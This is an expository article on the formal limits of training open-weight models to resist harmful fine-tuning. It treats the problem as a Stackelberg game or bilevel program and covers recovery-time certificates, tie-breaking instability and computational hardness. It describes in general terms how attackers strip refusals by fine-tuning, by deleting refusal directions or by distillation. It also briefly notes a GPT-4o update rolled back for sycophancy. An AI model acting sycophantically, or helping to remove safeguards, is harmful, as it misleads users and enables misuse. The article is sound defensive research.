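# Formal limits on training a model to withstand an adversary's future optimization

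## What does it mean to train a model against future fine-tuning?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Before publishing one, the developer usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes also tries to remove dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads the model can then undo that work with further training. A model is tamper-resistant if its safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights, or are hard to remove. For several years researchers have tried to train models to be tamper-resistant before release, which means optimizing a model against an optimization that someone else will run later.

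Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. One party commits to a choice, knowing that the other will see it and respond. Mathematicians study the same structure as bilevel optimization. Both theories long predate language models, and much of them carries over.

### Weights, training and release

A language model is a long list of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed recipe that uses them to predict text. A loss function scores how badly the model does on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the weights a short way in the opposite direction. One step looks like this:

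$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \nabla L(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. The step size at which training starts to overshoot depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new, usually small, dataset. It uses the same update rule whether the dataset teaches the model to answer customer complaints or to help with a nerve agent.

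Undoing a model's safety training can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing power.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can correct mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that has more than three million downloads a month and that the company cannot withdraw. A hosting company can also filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are and cut off abusive ones. None of this works on a copy that runs on someone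 else's computer, where the user can switch the filter off.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), open models trailed closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Possibly for this reason, some developers have started to make publishing a model's weights a separate decision. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a December 2026 policy under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek must approve a model's open-weight release separately from its hosted service.

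### What the attacker can do, and wants

The defender is the developer, who sets the model's weights before releasing them. The attacker then has full access to those weights and chooses the training data, the optimizer (plain gradient descent or a variant), the step size, which weights to train and how long to train them. The defender knows none of these choices in advance and doesn't have the attacker's data.

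This training is meant to withstand only attackers with limited resources. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with much less computing power than it took to train the model, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. Someone with enough to train their own model could leave out the safeguards, and no property of the released weights would stop them. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, also exclude attackers who have the resources to distill the model (train a new one to imitate it). The attack budget is the training steps, data and computing power available to an attacker within these limits.

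The attacker wants a model that is harmful but still capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing defences, counts an attack only if the model afterwards complies with more harmful requests and loses no more than 10 percent of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without the capability limit, some attacks produced models that looked very harmful by the usual refusal measures but had lost much of the competence that would make their help worth having. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against one way of deleting refusals, defines a single payoff for the attacker that rises with harmful compliance and falls with the cost of the attack and any drop in capability below a set threshold.

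A defender can succeed even when harmful fine-tuning removes the safeguards, by making that fine-tuning reliably ruin the whole model so that the attacker is left with nothing useful.

### The problem as a bilevel program

Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, defines the general problem as follows. A leader picks a decision. For each decision the leader might pick, a follower solves an optimization problem of their own, and the solutions to that problem form the follower's best-response set. The leader then chooses the decision that turns out best once the follower has responded. With the letters that Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, use for the two objectives, and with the defender's loss of usefulness as a term of its own, the open-weight version is

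$$\min_{x}\; P(x,y) + \lambda R(x) \quad \text{where} \quad y \in \Theta(x) = \arg\min_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} Q(x,y').$$

- $x$ is the set of weights that the defender releases.
- $y$ is the set of weights that the attacker ends up with, out of the collection $\mathcal{Y}$ of all the weights the attacker could choose.
- $P(x,y)$ is the harm that the model can do after the attack.
- $R(x)$ is the usefulness that the model has lost because of the defence, before anyone attacks it, and $\lambda$ is the importance that the defender attaches to this.
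- $Q(x,y)$ is what the attacker minimizes: the loss of $y$ on the harmful task, plus a penalty for any general capability lost on the way, plus the price of getting from $x$ to $y$.
- $\Theta(x)$ is the attacker's best response, meaning every choice that minimizes $Q$ once $x$ is public.

The term $R$ is necessary because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a defender can get excellent resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

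The price term inside $Q$ matters even more. Suppose training cost nothing. Then $Q$ would no longer depend on $x$ at all, the attacker would arrive at the same weights whatever the defender had published, and there would be no point in defending anything. A toy model with a single weight shows how this goes. Let $h$ be the value of the weight at which the model is most harmful, and let the attacker minimize $(y-h)^2 + c\,(y-x)^2$, where $c$ is the price of moving. Setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives

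$$y - h = \frac{c}{1+c}\,(x - h).$$

The attack leaves half of the distance that the defender put between the weight and $h$ when $c = 1$, and a tenth of it when $c = 1/9$. So a defender who can't move $x$ far without ruining the model has to look for weights that are hard for the attacker to move away from.

Salas mentions another way to read a bilevel program, which drops the idea of a game altogether. There is only the leader's problem, and the lower level is the leader's model of how the follower will react. This is probably the more accurate reading for open weights. The developer never meets the attacker, doesn't know $Q$, and has to write one down. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, is an example of doing so by hand: the company took gpt-oss and fine-tuned it for the greatest capability it could reach in biology and cybersecurity,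 to see how bad the response to a release might be. On the tests of frontier risk, the result still fell short of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Tamirisa and colleagues had already automated the idea in 2024, with a training method that simulates attacks on the current weights and improves the model's state after the attack, plus a term for retained usefulness. (The program as written also leaves open which choice the attacker makes when several are equally good, and an optimistic rule and a pessimistic one can give different answers.)

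All this resembles an older and better-known technique, ordinary adversarial training, but the differences are large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) the attacker adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to an input $z$, say by changing some pixels of a picture, and the developer trains against the worst disturbance in a fixed set $S$:

$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\, \max_{\delta \in S} L(x;\, z+\delta)$$

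When the attacker perturbs an input, the set $S$ bounds the perturbation in advance, and the attacker cannot change the weights. The attacker maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes. In fine-tuning, the attacker changes the weights, and only the budget limits how far. $Q$ is also not simply the negative of $P$, because the attacker cares about capability and expense as well as harm. Finding a bad $\delta$ takes a handful of gradient computations on one input, whereas finding $y$ takes a training run, and a defender training against $y$ needs a great many such runs.

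### Recovery time

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Test results are consistent with this. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and for every one they found an attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while leaving capability mostly intact. Classifying models only as tamper-resistant or not would therefore give the same answer for all 21, which is little help in choosing between them.

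Researchers therefore began to measure resistance by how much training an attack needs. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) called resistance strong if no amount of training takes the model past a set level of harmfulness, and weak if getting there takes many steps. *Representation Noising* (2024) adopted the weak version and aimed to maximize the minimum number of training steps that a successful attack needs.

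Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give the definition its current form. Let $L_D$ be the average loss on the attacker's dataset $D$. An attack protocol $A$ fixes which weights to train, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and any random sampling of data. Starting from the released weights $x$, the recovery time at threshold $\epsilon$ is

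$$\tau^{\epsilon}(x;A) = \inf\{\,t \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}_A\, L_D(x_t) \le \epsilon\,\},$$

the first step at which the expected loss on the harmful task falls to $\epsilon$ or below. If that never happens, the recovery time is infinite. Since the defender doesn't know which protocol the attacker will use, the number that counts is the smallest one over a whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ of protocols:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(x) = \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(x;A).$$

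The minimum makes a big difference in the one-weight model. Let the harmful loss be $\frac{1}{2}(x-h)^2$. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between $x$ and $h$ by $1-\eta$, and the loss by $(1-\eta)^2$. Cutting the loss to a hundredth of its starting value takes an attacker 22 steps with step size 0.1 and 4 with step size 0.5. With step size 1, a single step lands exactly on $h$. The starting weight is the same in all three cases, so a developer who tested only step size 0.1 would report a recovery time 22 times the true minimum.

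A resistance certificate is a guaranteed lower bound on recovery time. In the notation of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues it has the form

$$B(\gamma(x)) \le \tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(x),$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is some quantity describing the release, such as how much information about the harmful data remains in the weights, and $B$ turns that quantity into a number of steps. The inequality has to hold for every release in a stated class and every attack in the family. If the family contains just one protocol, the certificate is attack-relative: "22 steps" is a correct certificate for the toy model against step size 0.1, and it is false as soon as the attacker may choose. A bound of one step is worth nothing, because any attack that starts above the threshold needs at least that many.

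Optimization steps are easy to count, but they may not be the right measure of an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle obtaining the training data is. An attacker may also transform the weights before training starts. The definition counts only the steps after that, so a certificate about total compute has to account for the transformation separately.

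### Accidents and attacks

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts Qi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. Hossain and colleagues accordingly distinguish accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model for an ordinary purpose and weakens its safeguards as a side effect, from malicious tampering. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues make much the same distinction between a "safety regime" without adversaries and a "security regime" with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget.

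The two settings need different measurements. Someone who causes an accident mostly uses a standard optimizer with standard settings and isn't looking for a way around the defence, so tests of a few common protocols are informative. A skilled attacker reads the paper describing the defence, tries many settings and keeps whatever works, so the relevant figure is the minimum over a wide family of protocols, which can be far smaller. The theorems also differ between the two settings. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that one technique slows ordinary training, but also that an attacker with sufficient knowledge can restore the speed by enlarging the model. They add that even a defence that forces attackers to spend a substantial training budget deters only those with little skill or money, and would not stop a state.

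Many ordinary users download a model to fine-tune it for something harmless, and the term $R(x)$ can easily miss the loss to them if a defence prevents this. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists the ability to learn harmless tasks as an optional condition for a good defence, and warns that a model which resists all training would give well-meaning people a reason to break the defence themselves.

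Three questions remain: how much recovery time a defender can gain by choosing $x$ well, how much computation it takes to find such an $x$, and how much of the resistance disappears when the attacker minimizes a different $Q$ from the one the defender wrote down.

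## What can the defender guarantee by moving first?

The defender moves first by releasing the weights, which the attacker sees before choosing an attack. In many games, a player does better by making a first move that can't be taken back, even though the opponent sees it before responding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

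| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players move at once. Up gives the leader one unit more than Down whatever the follower does, so the leader plays Up. The follower expects this and plays Left, and the leader gets 1. Suppose instead that the leader publicly commits to Down beforehand. The follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. A non-binding promise to play Down would not work, because the follower knows the leader could gain a unit by switching back to Up.

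Publishing weights is about as firm a commitment as a company can make, since it can't recall the copies. Adding a defence that makes the model a little less useful is like playing Down. The developer would rather avoid the loss of usefulness, but accepting it visibly may change what the attacker does.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general version. They compared the leader's payoffs with those in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game, meaning the outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing their own choice alone. In two-player finite games where the leader can commit to a mixed strategy (a set of probabilities over the available choices), the leader's payoffs as a set are at least as high as the Nash payoffs. The core of the argument is short. Take any Nash equilibrium and let the leader commit to their own half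 of it. The follower's half is still a best response, so the leader loses nothing, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

### Randomness that the attacker can see

The condition about mixed strategies matters a lot. In Conitzer's game, the leader can commit to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. The follower knows these probabilities but not which row will be played, and still prefers Right, which gives the follower a payoff of 1 with probability 0.51. The leader's average payoff is then $0.49 \cdot 3 + 0.51 \cdot 2 = 2.49$, and the leader can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 by moving the probabilities closer to one half.

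According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the leader's best commitment in a non-degenerate finite game is a pure strategy (one definite choice), then that choice and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. So whenever the best commitment gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium, it involves randomizing.

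Some security agencies commit to randomized schedules. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems that plan airport security, Coast Guard patrols and ticket inspections this way. Someone who watches an airport for a month can learn how often guards cover each terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow.

A developer of open weights has no equivalent. They could train two defended checkpoints and flip a coin to decide which one to publish, but the attacker would download the published one and attack it. Conitzer points out that randomizing over which pure strategy to commit to gains nothing when the follower sees the outcome, because an average over several visible choices can't be better than the best of them. In the example, it could never give the leader more than 2. Shipping a model that makes random choices while it runs wouldn't help either, since the attacker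 controls the computer and can remove the randomness. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints produces a third checkpoint, whose harmfulness may be far from the average of the other two.

Moving first can be a disadvantage without hidden randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to choosing each move with probability one-third breaks even on average, but one who commits to Rock loses every round to an opponent who plays Paper. The theorem of von Stengel and Zamir therefore gives no guarantee to a developer without hidden randomness, and whether publishing first helps depends on what the attacker wants.

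### Attackers who want more than harm

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. If the players can randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that committing first neither helps nor hurts. If the first player must make a single choice that the other can see, moving first is no better than moving second or at the same time, and may be worse. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, studied a zero-sum game between an image classifier and an adversary who makes small changes to its inputs. With a finite dataset, the classifier's equilibrium loss is at least as high when it moves first as when the adversary moves first, or when both move at once and may randomize.

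Someone who attacks an open-weight model is not playing a zero-sum game, and this is good news for the defender. The attacker's payoff in *Decoy Direction Optimization* shows why. With $x$ for the released weights and $a$ for the attack, it has the form

$$u_A(x,a) = H(x,a) - \kappa\,[\,m - U(x,a)\,]_+ - c(a).$$

- $H(x,a)$ is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with after the attack.
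- $U(x,a)$ is the model's score on a test of general ability after the attack, and $m$ is the score below which the attacker starts to mind.
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ is the shortfall if there is one and zero otherwise, and $\kappa$ is the weight that the attacker puts on it.
- $c(a)$ is the cost of the attack.

Suppose a harsh attack gets 90 percent compliance but leaves the model one point short of $m$, with $\kappa = 0.5$ and a cost of 0.1. Its payoff is $0.9 - 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.3$. A gentler attack at the same cost gets 50 percent compliance and does no damage, for a payoff of 0.4. The attacker therefore chooses the gentler attack, whereas a zero-sum attacker would choose the harsh one because it produces more harmful answers.

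The defender in this formulation adds up harmful compliance after the attacker's best response, any shortfall in the model's usefulness before an attack, and the resources needed to make the defence. When several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worst for the defender. *Decoy Direction Optimization* also defines a measure that a developer could state as a guarantee: the highest compliance that any attack in a given family reaches while keeping general ability at or above $m$. A defence deters the family at level $q$ if this number is below $q$.

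The paper's tests show how the capability term can change the reading of a result. Attackers tried for up to eight rounds to delete the refusals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They reached 65 percent compliance against the decoy defence and 58 percent against the best defence that relied on training. Compliance peaked at 60 percent against ReFAT, another trained defence, but the first round already cut the model's conversation score from 7.37 out of 10 to 2.46. The paper counts this against ReFAT because it sacrificed quality for low compliance. Under the payoff above, it looks more like a point in ReFAT's favour, because ability after the attack appears only in the attacker's payoff, and a model that works only until someone tampers with it is worth less to the attacker.

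The paper also derives a bound on compliance, which is about as close to a formal guarantee as this defence gets. The attack estimates which internal signals carry refusal and deletes them. If the deleted signals overlap with the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$, and compliance rises by at most $L$ per unit of overlap, then the attack adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to compliance. But $L$ is assumed and nobody has measured it, and the bound on the overlap applies only to a fixed estimate. It doesn't cover attackers who estimate again after each round, including those who reached 65 percent. The attack family also excludes fine-tuning. Since $a$ can be any attack, the payoff still applies to attackers who train the model, but the numbers do not.

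### A game with a jump

In a small made-up game that combines these ideas, the defender chooses the strength $x$ of a defence, from 0 to 1. The attacker sees $x$ and either misuses the model or abstains.

- Misuse pays the attacker $6 - 8x$ and costs the defender $10 + 4x$.
- Abstaining pays the attacker 2 and costs the defender $2 + 4x$.

The term $4x$ is the usefulness the defender loses because of the defence, whatever the attacker does. Misuse adds 8 to the defender's loss. The attacker's 2 is what they can get by doing something else.

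If both players chose at the same time, the defender would set $x = 0$, since a stronger defence only adds to the loss once the attacker's choice is fixed. The attacker would then misuse the model, for a payoff of 6 rather than the 2 from abstaining, and the defender would lose 10. If the defender moves first instead, the attacker responds to the chosen $x$. They misuse the model if $6 - 8x > 2$, which means $x < 0.5$, and abstain if $x$ is above 0.5.

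| Defence $x$ | Misuse pays the attacker | Attacker's choice | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | misuse | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.08 | misuse | 11.96 |
| 0.5 | 2 | either | 4 or 12 |
| 0.51 | 1.92 | abstain | 4.04 |
| 1 | −2 | abstain | 6 |

So commitment lowers the defender's loss from 10 to about 4, but only because the attacker's payoff is not simply the defender's loss. If it were, misuse would beat abstaining by 8 at every $x$, so the defender could do no better than $x = 0$ and would lose 10 whoever moved first.

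A weak defence is worse than none in this game. At $x = 0.49$, the defender gives up almost half as much usefulness as it would with a full defence, and the attacker still misuses the model. The loss jumps at $x = 0.5$.

At $x = 0.5$, the outcome depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. Under the optimistic rule, which gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker abstains and the defender loses 4, the lowest loss possible. Under the pessimistic rule, which gives the weak one, the attacker misuses the model and the defender loses 12, more than at any other point in the range. The defender can avoid the tie by choosing $x = 0.5 + \delta$ for some small positive $\delta$, at a loss of $4 + 4\delta$. A smaller positive $\delta$ always lowers the loss, but $\delta = 0$ brings it back up to 12. Under the pessimistic rule, the defender can therefore get as close to 4 as they like but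 never reach it, so there is no best defence.

von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that in finite games with mixed commitments, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, and that for almost all games this interval is a single number. Game theorists often cite such results to justify assuming friendly ties, where the follower chooses the leader's preferred option among equally good responses. Bulinski and colleagues show why this isn't enough. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another, equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The damage from an unfriendly tie is also usually not trivial, because for payoffs drawn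 from a range of width proportional to $W$, the probability of an unstable optimum with a gap of $\Delta$ or less is at most of order $\Delta/W$.

Committing to a single checkpoint instead of a lottery does not rule out this instability, because the theorem is about games with a finite list of pure choices and a developer has a practically continuous range of checkpoints. In the game above, every payoff is linear in $x$, so $x$ works exactly like the probability of using a full defence instead of none. The optimum at 0.5 is unstable, with a gap of 8. A developer who could choose only between 0 and 1 would choose 1 and lose 6, and the attacker would then prefer abstaining by 4 units. Minimizing the loss over the whole range instead moves the defender to the point where the attacker is indifferent between attacking and abstaining.

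Reading $x$ as a probability also shows how much more the defender loses when the attacker can see which version they have. Suppose the defender had only the two extreme versions and used the full defence with probability 0.51. If the attacker couldn't see which version they had, their average payoff from misuse would be 1.92, they would abstain, and the defender would lose 4.04. If the attacker can see it, they misuse the undefended version whenever they get it, and the defender's average loss is $0.49 \cdot 10 + 0.51 \cdot 6 = 7.96$.

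A sensible developer would stay some distance above the threshold. At $x = 0.6$ the loss is 4.4, and the attacker prefers abstaining by 0.8. The distance needed depends on how far real attackers stray from their best response and how finely the developer can adjust the defence. Bulinski and colleagues mention security games with extra constraints in which the defender can't make the tiny adjustment that breaks a tie, so the optimistic value overstates what the defender can achieve. Training a model to resist tampering is probably similar, since a developer can't set an attacker's payoff precisely.

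### When a best defence exists

The behaviour at 0.5 is an instance of a general result. Bolte and colleagues define two versions of the defender's objective, depending on which of the attacker's best responses one assumes:

$$\varphi_o(x) = \inf_{y \in \Theta(x)} P(x,y), \qquad \varphi_p(x) = \sup_{y \in \Theta(x)} P(x,y).$$

As before, $P$ is the harm after the attack and $\Theta(x)$ is the set of best responses to the release $x$. The optimistic version $\varphi_o$ uses the least harmful best response, and the pessimistic version $\varphi_p$ uses the most harmful one.

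If $P$ and the attacker's objective $Q$ are continuous, and the set of weights available to the attacker is compact (for lists of numbers, closed and bounded), then a best response exists for every $x$, and $\varphi_o$ is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never higher than the values it approaches nearby. The proof considers a sequence of releases that converges to $x$ and the least harmful best response to each. Because the attacker's set is compact, a subsequence of these responses converges to some $y$, and a theorem of Claude Berge implies that $y$ is a best response to $x$. The least harmful best response to $x$ is therefore at most as harmful as $y$, so $\varphi_o$ can't jump upwards in the limit.

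A lower semicontinuous function reaches its minimum on any closed and bounded set. If the defender's own set of possible releases is closed and bounded, and lost usefulness varies continuously with the weights, a best defence therefore exists under friendly ties. The pessimistic version $\varphi_p$ is upper semicontinuous, so it may jump up in the limit but not down. Such a function always reaches its maximum, which is of no use to someone who wants to minimize it. (Existence is also a much weaker property than being able to find the minimum with a reasonable amount of computation.)

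The corollary requires the attacker's set to be the same for every release. Open weights meet this condition if the attacker can choose any weights and is penalized for distance from the release, but a hard limit of, say, 500 training steps makes the reachable set depend on $x$. If the penalty is the number of training steps, it rises in whole units, so $Q$ isn't continuous. However, computers store each weight with a fixed number of bits, so a given architecture has only finitely many checkpoints, and one of them must be best under either rule. In the game above, a defender who could set $x$ only in steps of 0.01 would have a best pessimistic choice at 0.51. The best checkpoint may still be right next to the worst one.

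Gao and colleagues proved that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists in a related problem, where the leader picks the weights of a classifier with a fixed width and depth, and the follower moves each input by at most a fixed distance. The proof requires the network's outputs and the loss to vary continuously, and its supporting lemmas assume a bound on the size of the weights. The equilibrium network is the one that ideal adversarial training would produce, and for one loss function it has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with the same width and depth. Earlier work had mostly treated the two players as moving at once, in which case an equilibrium exists only if they choose probability distributions, which isn't how anyone deploys a network. Gao and colleagues also proved that adding ordinary accuracy to the objective gives a network that is at least as accurate on normal inputs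 but at most as robust.

The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning, because its follower changes inputs rather than weights and its game is zero-sum. The first difference probably matters less. If an attacker can move the weights by at most a fixed distance and cares only about harm, the worst harm within that distance changes continuously with the released weights. The same kind of argument then shows that this harm has a minimum over any closed and bounded set of releases. Ties don't matter here either, because attacks that the attacker values equally do the defender equal harm. The jump appears once the attacker cares about something else, such as capability or cost, because a tiny change in the released weights can then switch the attacker to a very different response.

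### The price of starting over

In the game above, the defender can make misuse as unattractive as they want within the range, down to a payoff of −2. Real defenders face a limit. An attacker who can change every weight can overwrite all of them and train the same architecture from nothing, which in principle can produce any model that the architecture is able to represent. Let $K(y)$ be the cost of producing the weights $y$, or a model just as good, without any help from the release. The attacker is free to ignore $x$, so for every release $x$

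$$\text{cost}(x \to y) \le K(y).$$

The inequality holds for every defence because it assumes nothing about the defence. A similar limit applies to recovery time. If the family of attack protocols includes one that discards the released weights and reaches the harmful threshold in $T$ steps, the recovery time is at most $T$, whatever the developer published. The recovery time can be infinite only if the family contains no such protocol. The one-weight model was too favourable to the defender in this respect, because its penalty for moving the weight grew with the square of the distance, without limit.

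Distillation can lower the ceiling further. A new model trained on the released model's outputs gains much of its ability but not necessarily its resistance, which may depend on the released model's particular weights rather than its outputs. If the released model never had some piece of dangerous knowledge, the new one won't have it either, and the attacker must also find data that teaches it. An attacker may also be able to use a different open model that is about as capable and has no special defence.

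Suppose that starting over (or switching to another model) gives the attacker a payoff of $V$ and does the same harm. The attacker's payoff from misuse is then the higher of $6 - 8x$ and $V$. If $V = 1$, nothing changes, because the attacker still abstains as soon as $x$ passes 0.5. If $V = 3$, misuse beats abstaining at every $x$. The defender's best choice is then $x = 0$, with a loss of 10, because any defence would make the model less useful without reducing the harm.

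$V$ is low for a hobbyist with one graphics card and high for a government, so the attack budget excludes attackers who can afford to train or distill their own model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* likewise presents its defence as one that makes the most common attacks harder but that a determined attacker with enough resources can still bypass.

The game can also show roughly when a defence is worth it if the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker will turn up. Suppose the attacker has $V = 3$ with probability $p$ and $V = 1$ otherwise. With a defence just above 0.5, the defender loses 12 if $V = 3$ and 4 if $V = 1$, or $4 + 8p$ on average. With no defence, the defender loses 10, so the defence is worth having if $p$ is below three-quarters. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because attackers can share their results. An audit cited in *Decoy Direction Optimization* found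 more than 8,600 open-weight checkpoints with altered safeguards in public repositories, with tens of millions of downloads. Once one well-funded attacker has broken the defence and uploaded the result, everyone else only has to download it, so the relevant $p$ is the probability that at least one such attacker exists and shares.

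## How hard is it to compute the best defence?

In a finite game against a single known attacker, computing the best commitment is easy. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala) summarizes a method that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response, then picks the best of these strategies. Finding each one is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

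Solving Conitzer's two-by-two game from the previous section takes two linear programs, one for each follower action. Let $p$ be the probability that the leader plays Up. Right is a best response if $p \le 1/2$, and the leader can then get at most 2.5, at $p = 1/2$. Left is a best response if $p \ge 1/2$, and the leader can then get at most 1. So the leader chooses $p = 1/2$ and relies on the follower, who is indifferent at that point, to choose Right.

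### Several kinds of attacker

A developer has to expect hobbyists, criminals and governments, all with different payoffs, which game theorists call different types of follower. Suppose the leader knows how likely each type is but not which one it will face. With ten possible attacks, the method above takes ten linear programs for one type, but with six types it has to check a million combinations of responses. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the leader's best strategy in this case is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones.

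The leader could settle for an approximation. A crude one is to pick a single type, commit optimally against it and ignore the rest. If there are $n$ types and the leader's payoffs are never negative, the best of these $n$ commitments achieves at least $1/n$ of the optimum, because some type must account for at least $1/n$ of the optimal total. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that guaranteeing a share of $1/n^{1-\epsilon}$ is NP-hard for every fixed $\epsilon > 0$. So in the worst case, planning for one well-chosen attacker is about as good as anything a computer can do quickly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers followers who can pretend to be a different type, and finds that even a meaningful approximation is then NP-hard, including when each follower has only a few actions.

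These results are about mixed commitments, but a developer who publishes weights makes a single visible choice. If the possible choices are listed explicitly, the best one is easy to compute even with several types of attacker. The developer works out how each type would respond to each choice, averages the results across types, and picks the choice with the best average. With 1,000 checkpoints, 50 attacks and six types, this takes 300,000 evaluations.

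A model with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which is too many to check one by one, so the developer needs some structure to guide the search. That structure can make the problem hard again. In the game with a jump, for example, every payoff was linear in the strength of the defence, so the strength worked exactly like a probability. A developer who divides a fixed budget among several defences of this kind therefore faces the mixed-commitment problem again, which is NP-hard when there are several types of attacker.

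### "There is a defence such that for every attack"

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One such problem, roughly, is whether a released model has an attack that costs less than $1,000 and reaches 60 percent compliance. The attack itself serves as the proof, if running it counts as a quick check.

Whether a defence works is the opposite kind of problem, since the claim is about every attack. One successful attack proves that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof of a yes. The developer's problem puts this one inside another:

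$$\exists x \;\; \forall a: \;\; H(x,a) \le q.$$

The problem is to decide whether there is a defence $x$ such that, for every attack $a$ within the budget, the harm $H$ stays at or below $q$. Problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, where the 2 is the number of alternating quantifiers. The second quantifier adds a level because, even after a defence is produced, someone still has to rule out every attack on it, which can be as hard as solving any problem in NP.

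Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya (2024), in *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs*, describe the gap between NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ by imagining a device that solves any NP problem on demand. The conjecture is that solving the hardest problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ would still take exponentially many uses of the device, or one use on an exponentially large input. Nobody has proved that $\Sigma_2^p$ is larger than NP, but most complexity theorists think it is.

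Bolte and colleagues proved that bilevel programs with continuous variables reach this second level. When $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials of degree at most five and each of the follower's variables lies between fixed bounds, deciding whether the leader can push the optimal value below a given number is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in $\Sigma_2^p$.

The proof encodes a number puzzle that was already known to be this hard. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of whole numbers and a range, whether the range contains a target that no selection from the list adds up to. With the list 1, 2, 6, the answer is yes for the range from 1 to 4, because no selection adds up to 4, and no for the range from 6 to 9. In the bilevel version, the leader's variables represent a target in binary and the follower's variables choose a selection. The follower minimizes the squared gap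 between the sum and the target, and the leader tries to maximize the smallest achievable gap. The gap counts negatively in the leader's objective, which therefore goes below zero exactly when the range contains a target that no selection adds up to.

In this part of the construction, the leader and follower optimise the same gap in opposite directions, so the hardness doesn't come from their caring about different quantities. The proof does require the follower to break ties in the leader's favour. An extra follower variable penalises the leader for using values other than 0 and 1, but if the follower breaks ties against the leader, every choice receives the same penalty. The theorem therefore covers only the optimistic version of the problem.

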